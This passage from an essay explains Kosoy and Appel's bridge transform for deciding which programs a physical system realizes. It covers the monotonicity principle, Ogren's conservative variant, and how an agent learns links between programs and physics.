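An inert rock and a working calculator are the two extremes. The rock is equally likely to be warm whether P returns 0 or 1, so d = 0 and the bound is 1, which is consistent with P not running at all. The calculator runs P and displays its output, so the two distributions do not overlap. Then d = 1 and the bound is 0, so P is certainly realized.

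Putnam's relabelling doesn't change this result, because the transform compares the rock's physical states directly and d doesn't depend on what we call them. To make the rock run P, someone would have to change the joint belief so that the rock's temperature depended on P's output.

The lamp's 0.4 is the highest probability with which a machine could ignore P's output and still match the table. It need not be the probability that P isn't running, because different machines can produce the same table. One machine runs P six times in ten and lights the lamp if P returns 0. The other four times, it ignores P and lights the lamp with a probability of 0.75. A second machine runs P every time, then lights the lamp with a probability of 0.9 if P returns 0 and 0.3 otherwise. If the agent's description of the second machine included the circuit that stores P's result, d would rise to 1.

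In Newcomb's problem, if Φ describes only the contents of the opaque box, d is |p1 − p2|, which was 0.02 for the predictor with 51% accuracy. Under the transform, 0.02 is the minimum probability that the contents of the box determine the agent's output, which is a clearer interpretation than 2% of the agent being in the predictor's head.

A predictor who reliably does the opposite of what the agent would like also produces d = 1, since a distance has no sign. The agent can still respond correctly, because its joint belief records which output goes with which contents.

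### Fixing part of an answer

With more than two possible outputs, α can narrow down the output without determining it completely. For example, if the lamp that lights up for even sums is on, α can contain every list on which the sum is even. The physical state then determines that the sum is even, but not what the sum is.

The transform also helps with the box that contains a million dollars if exactly one of X and Y is 1, where X is the agent's output and Y is the answer to an unrelated problem. Suppose the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about both, and the box is full. Then α can contain two lists, one with X = 1 and Y = 0 and the other with X = 0 and Y = 1. The full box determines that X and Y differ, but not the value of either. The box passed the original test because that test changed X while keeping Y the same. The transform lets s change both at once, so it doesn't conclude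 that the agent's program is realized. If the agent later learns that Y = 0, the full box then determines that X = 1.

### Why a single probability will not do

Suppose the agent replaces its Knightian uncertainty about P with a probability of 0.5 for each output. It also thinks the rock is equally likely to be warm or cool, whatever P returns. Each of the four combinations of output and rock temperature then has a probability of 0.25.

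Suppose P is unrealized in some part u of the cases where it returns 0 and the rock is warm. If we change every output to 1, this part joins the cases where P already returned 1 and the rock was warm. Together they have a probability of 0.25 + u, but the belief allows only 0.25, so u must be 0. The same argument applies to the other three combinations, and the inert rock counts as running P with certainty. (Strictly, this holds for distributions that add up to 1, and partial ones leave some slack.)

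With ordinary probabilities, then, the transform counts nearly every program as always running. In the lamp example, we could move probability from one output to the other because the belief included distributions under which P was certain to return 1. We can't do that when the belief is a single distribution.

Kosoy adds that an agent must also have Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it will take one box, and both options have a loss of 100. To evaluate taking one box, it keeps only the part of its belief in which it does so. That part has a total probability of 0.9, so the agent counts a loss of 0.9 × 100 = 90. It counts a loss of only 10 for taking both boxes, so it would prefer whichever option it thought was less likely. If it has complete Knightian uncertainty about its choice, each option gets its full weight. It then values the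 two options as FDT does, provided that its joint belief connects its output to an accurate forecast.

A related problem arises when the agent is certain of a program's output. Every list in Γ that the agent takes seriously gives 4 for 2 + 2, whatever the physical state, so the program that adds 2 and 2 is always realized. Kosoy accepts this consequence. But it means that someone who has found out what P returns will conclude that P is realized, even if she is considering only the rock. To get a useful answer about the rock, she has to set aside what she knows about P, much as Leong recommended erasing information.

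This seems to make it subjective whether a program is realized. Kosoy and Appel raise this objection and tentatively reply that an agent that has learned P's output is part of the physical world, so the world now fixes that output, and a second agent who knows that the first is rational should agree. That seems right if the question is about the whole universe, but it doesn't help with the question about the rock, because the rock doesn't change when someone learns the answer.

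### Never certain that a program isn't running

For the lamp, the probability that P is realized can be anything from 0.6 to 1. The upper limit is always 1, even for the rock. The greatest probability that an agent has made a certain series of observations is also 1 in every case, because one can always extend the description of the world to include another copy of the agent that makes them. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore studies only the greatest probability that the agent has *not* made them.

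Kosoy explained to Filan that we can describe the same world in terms of people, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and that a finer description may reveal programs that a coarser one missed. For all the agent knows, there is something smaller than quantum fields that encodes suffering humans. Kosoy and Appel want a finer description to narrow down what the agent believes, so they can't let a coarse description rule out a program that a finer one might reveal.

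As a result, a preference that a certain program not run can never affect the agent's choices. The agent judges every option by its worst case, and in the worst case the program runs whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel call the resulting restriction on preferences the monotonicity principle: for given outputs, realizing more programs can never make things worse.

A selfish agent whose only possible experiences are of a red room and a green room must consider seeing neither at least as bad as seeing only one, and seeing only one at least as bad as seeing both. So it can't regard seeing the red room as worse than seeing nothing. More generally, for a selfish agent of this kind, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad. For one that cares about the world, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and creating another, disconnected world is never bad,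 however miserable its inhabitants.

Most people would reject these preferences. Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses, roughly in order of plausibility. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, and there is little reason to expect evolution to have made them so. The formalism may simply be wrong. People who think some lives are worse than death may assign some probability to an afterlife. Or perhaps we should accept the principle. Kosoy later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

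### Ogren's conservative version

In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a way to avoid the monotonicity principle, based on an idea of Kosoy's. The original transform, which Ogren calls liberal, keeps every distribution that meets the two requirements. Ogren's conservative bridge transform starts with only the distributions in which the physical state leaves open as many lists as possible, then adds whatever the rules for reassigning outputs and mixing distributions require. Roughly, under the conservative transform a program doesn't run unless the joint belief gives a reason why it must.

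For the rock, the conservative transform gives the answer most people would expect, that P doesn't run. For the lamp, every distribution the transform keeps that adds up to 1 gives a probability of exactly 0.4 that P is unrealized, so the probability that P runs is now 0.6 instead of anything from 0.6 to 1.

An agent using this version can prefer that a program not run. It can also care about all of its copies, whereas Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent cared only about the best-off one. Ogren proved that the conservative transform can produce every belief about realized programs that meets the theory's coherence conditions, including beliefs that certain programs aren't running. Under those conditions, if P's output determines whether a second program runs, P must run too.

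The drawback is that the agent can be confidently wrong. If a machine always runs P but adds noise before it lights the lamp, the conservative transform still gives a 0.4 probability that P is unrealized. The agent will have to revise this estimate if it looks inside the machine.

Ogren also points out that learning more can bring back a possibility that the conservative transform had excluded. Suppose a world has only one possible physical state, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about P. The conservative transform implies that P doesn't run. If the agent then becomes certain that P returns 0, the transform implies that P does run, although nothing physical has changed. Under the liberal transform, learning more never brings back an excluded possibility.

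Nobody has yet proved that an agent using the conservative transform can learn from experience, or worked out how much it would lose while learning. Ogren calls this the biggest gap in the theory. Nobody has listed reasonable properties and shown that only one transform has them all, so there could be a better one. Several of the proofs about quantum mechanics rely on the monotonicity principle and may need replacing. Kosoy thinks that part of the principle survives as a limit on learning, because an agent can find out that a program is running but can't become confident that it isn't.

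### A written page and a tiled floor

Suppose the scribe copies this calculator's display and Φ describes only her page. The page then shows 0 if P returns 0 and 1 if P returns 1. So d = 1, as for the calculator, and P is certainly realized.

This is reasonable as a statement about the universe, since something presumably ran P for the page to be right, but it doesn't identify what ran P. Adding the calculator and the scribe to Φ doesn't help, because the transform produces one α for the whole physical state and doesn't divide it among objects. If we apply the transform separately to the Paris calculator, the Tokyo calculator and the page, each gets a distance of 1, so the transform can't distinguish instances from traces. This result fits Demski's weaker claim that anything that depends on the agent has the agent somewhere in its computation or its past.

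In Ogren's example, 7 × 9 is unrealized only if nobody has ever keyed it into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 items in a 7 by 9 grid. If 7 × 9 had been 64, a floor with seven rows of nine tiles would have had 64 tiles, so the floor fixes the product even if the tiler never multiplied or counted anything. Chalmers would not say that the floor implements multiplication, since its tiles don't respond to one another as the steps of a calculation must. "Realized" is therefore a broader term than "run", as most people would use that word.

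The choice of program matters too. If P returns only the agent's choice, then a predictor who reads only the decisive line of the agent's code makes a forecast that fixes P's output, so P is realized. A program that returns a complete record of the agent's reasoning may be unrealized, as far as the forecast shows, because the forecast doesn't fix that record. Ogren similarly notes that one can know roughly how a person would react to something without the world realizing the full computation of her reaction. A richer output therefore excludes shortcuts of this kind, but it doesn't exclude traces, because a full transcript of the reasoning fixes the record as well as the reasoning itself does.

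Kosoy would not regard the missing location as a fault. When Filan asked whether ten copies of an agent should count for more than one, she answered that the number of copies is "not even a well-defined thing". Two copies could run on servers in different rooms, on servers side by side, or on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, and at some point in this series it becomes unclear whether there are still two. In Kosoy's view, the universe either runs the agent's program on a certain input or doesn't, perhaps with some probability. Copies are different only if their inputs are different, such as "red room" and "green room".

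Kosoy's agent doesn't count copies, so it avoids the mistake of betting on tails because a clerk would then make a thousand records of its decision. But someone who wonders whether she is the person in the room or the simulation in the machine gets no answer if both receive the same input, and on this view there is nothing more for her to find out.

The agent may not treat an output as its own choice even when the transform shows that its program runs on the input that produces it. Suppose someone runs the agent's code with false memories of having spent last year in prison. If the agent had to take responsibility for what its code does in such cases, it could never trust its memory, and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel's agent therefore takes responsibility only if the universe has also run its code on every earlier stage of the remembered history, and the actions in that history are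 ones it would really have taken. They call this definition tentative.

### Where the joint belief comes from

The bridge transform takes a joint belief about programs and physics and determines which programs are realized. It doesn't need a list of the objects that run them, so as a definition it avoids the circularity objection to the covariation test, which was that working out what would change requires a list of instances.

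However, the joint belief is an input to the transform, as the graph was for FDT. If the belief connects the rock's temperature to P, the transform implies that the rock realizes P. A real twin's behaviour won't count as evidence that the agent's program is running if the belief doesn't connect the twin to that program.

Suppose a screen displays the output of B, the disguised copy of the agent's program A. If the agent considers all four combinations of A's and B's outputs possible, a 1 on the screen fixes B's output but leaves A's open. If the agent has worked out that A and B always agree, it considers only two combinations possible, and a 1 on the screen fixes both outputs. The agent must therefore notice the equivalence, which was the hard part of finding the copy, before the transform can reveal that A is realized.

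Filan asked how much work it takes to specify the connections between programs and physics. Kosoy replied that the agent starts with a prior, a belief held before any evidence, under which "maybe we have this entanglement, maybe we have that entanglement", or perhaps none. Evidence then makes some hypotheses more likely than others. This is an advantage over a theory that needs someone to draw the graph, because the agent can learn the connections itself.

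However, it can learn only so much from evidence alone, because P has only one actual output. Two hypotheses may agree about what the screen shows given that output but disagree about what it would have shown given the other one, and no observation will ever distinguish them. Similarly, a calculator that displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048 might be showing the sum, or it might be stuck at 7336. We can try other sums, and after a thousand correct answers, "it displays the sum" is a much simpler hypothesis than a list of a thousand numbers that happen to be right. But the list also fits every answer so far, so we can exclude it only because it is less simple.

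Kosoy's prior is supposed to favour simple hypotheses, but which hypotheses are simple depends on how the agent describes the world. In one of her examples, someone throws a towel over an agent's camera. An agent that describes the world in terms of its own observations might well think that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, because "all pixels black" is a short description. A law that mentioned this camera would be very complicated in physical terms. The same reasoning counts against a connection between the agent's choice and Bruno the asteroid. If the agent accepts that gravity determines Bruno's orbit and that the predictor chose the asteroid or the rule to suit the agent, then d is correctly 0 for the orbit and 1 for the announcement. The agent also avoids Demski's difficulty about having already heard the name, because in Kosoy and Appel's theory it chooses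 a policy in advance and doesn't revise its belief after the announcement.

A measure of simplicity therefore does most of what Putnam thought a measure of similarity between worlds would have to do. Kosoy and Appel did not define one in their original work. Kosoy suggested adapting the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. No computer can calculate that prior exactly. A program's length also depends on the programming language, so two agents could start with different priors and disagree for a long time about what runs where.

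The agent can also gather evidence about connections between programs, such as the one between A and B, by experiment, because Kosoy and Appel give it a computer on which it can run any program. Kosoy expects that if such experiments had no downside, one could prove that the agent does as well as if it had known the results from the start. But running a program can have a downside in this theory, because it realizes the program. If the agent runs B to check whether B is a copy of itself, it causes B to be running.
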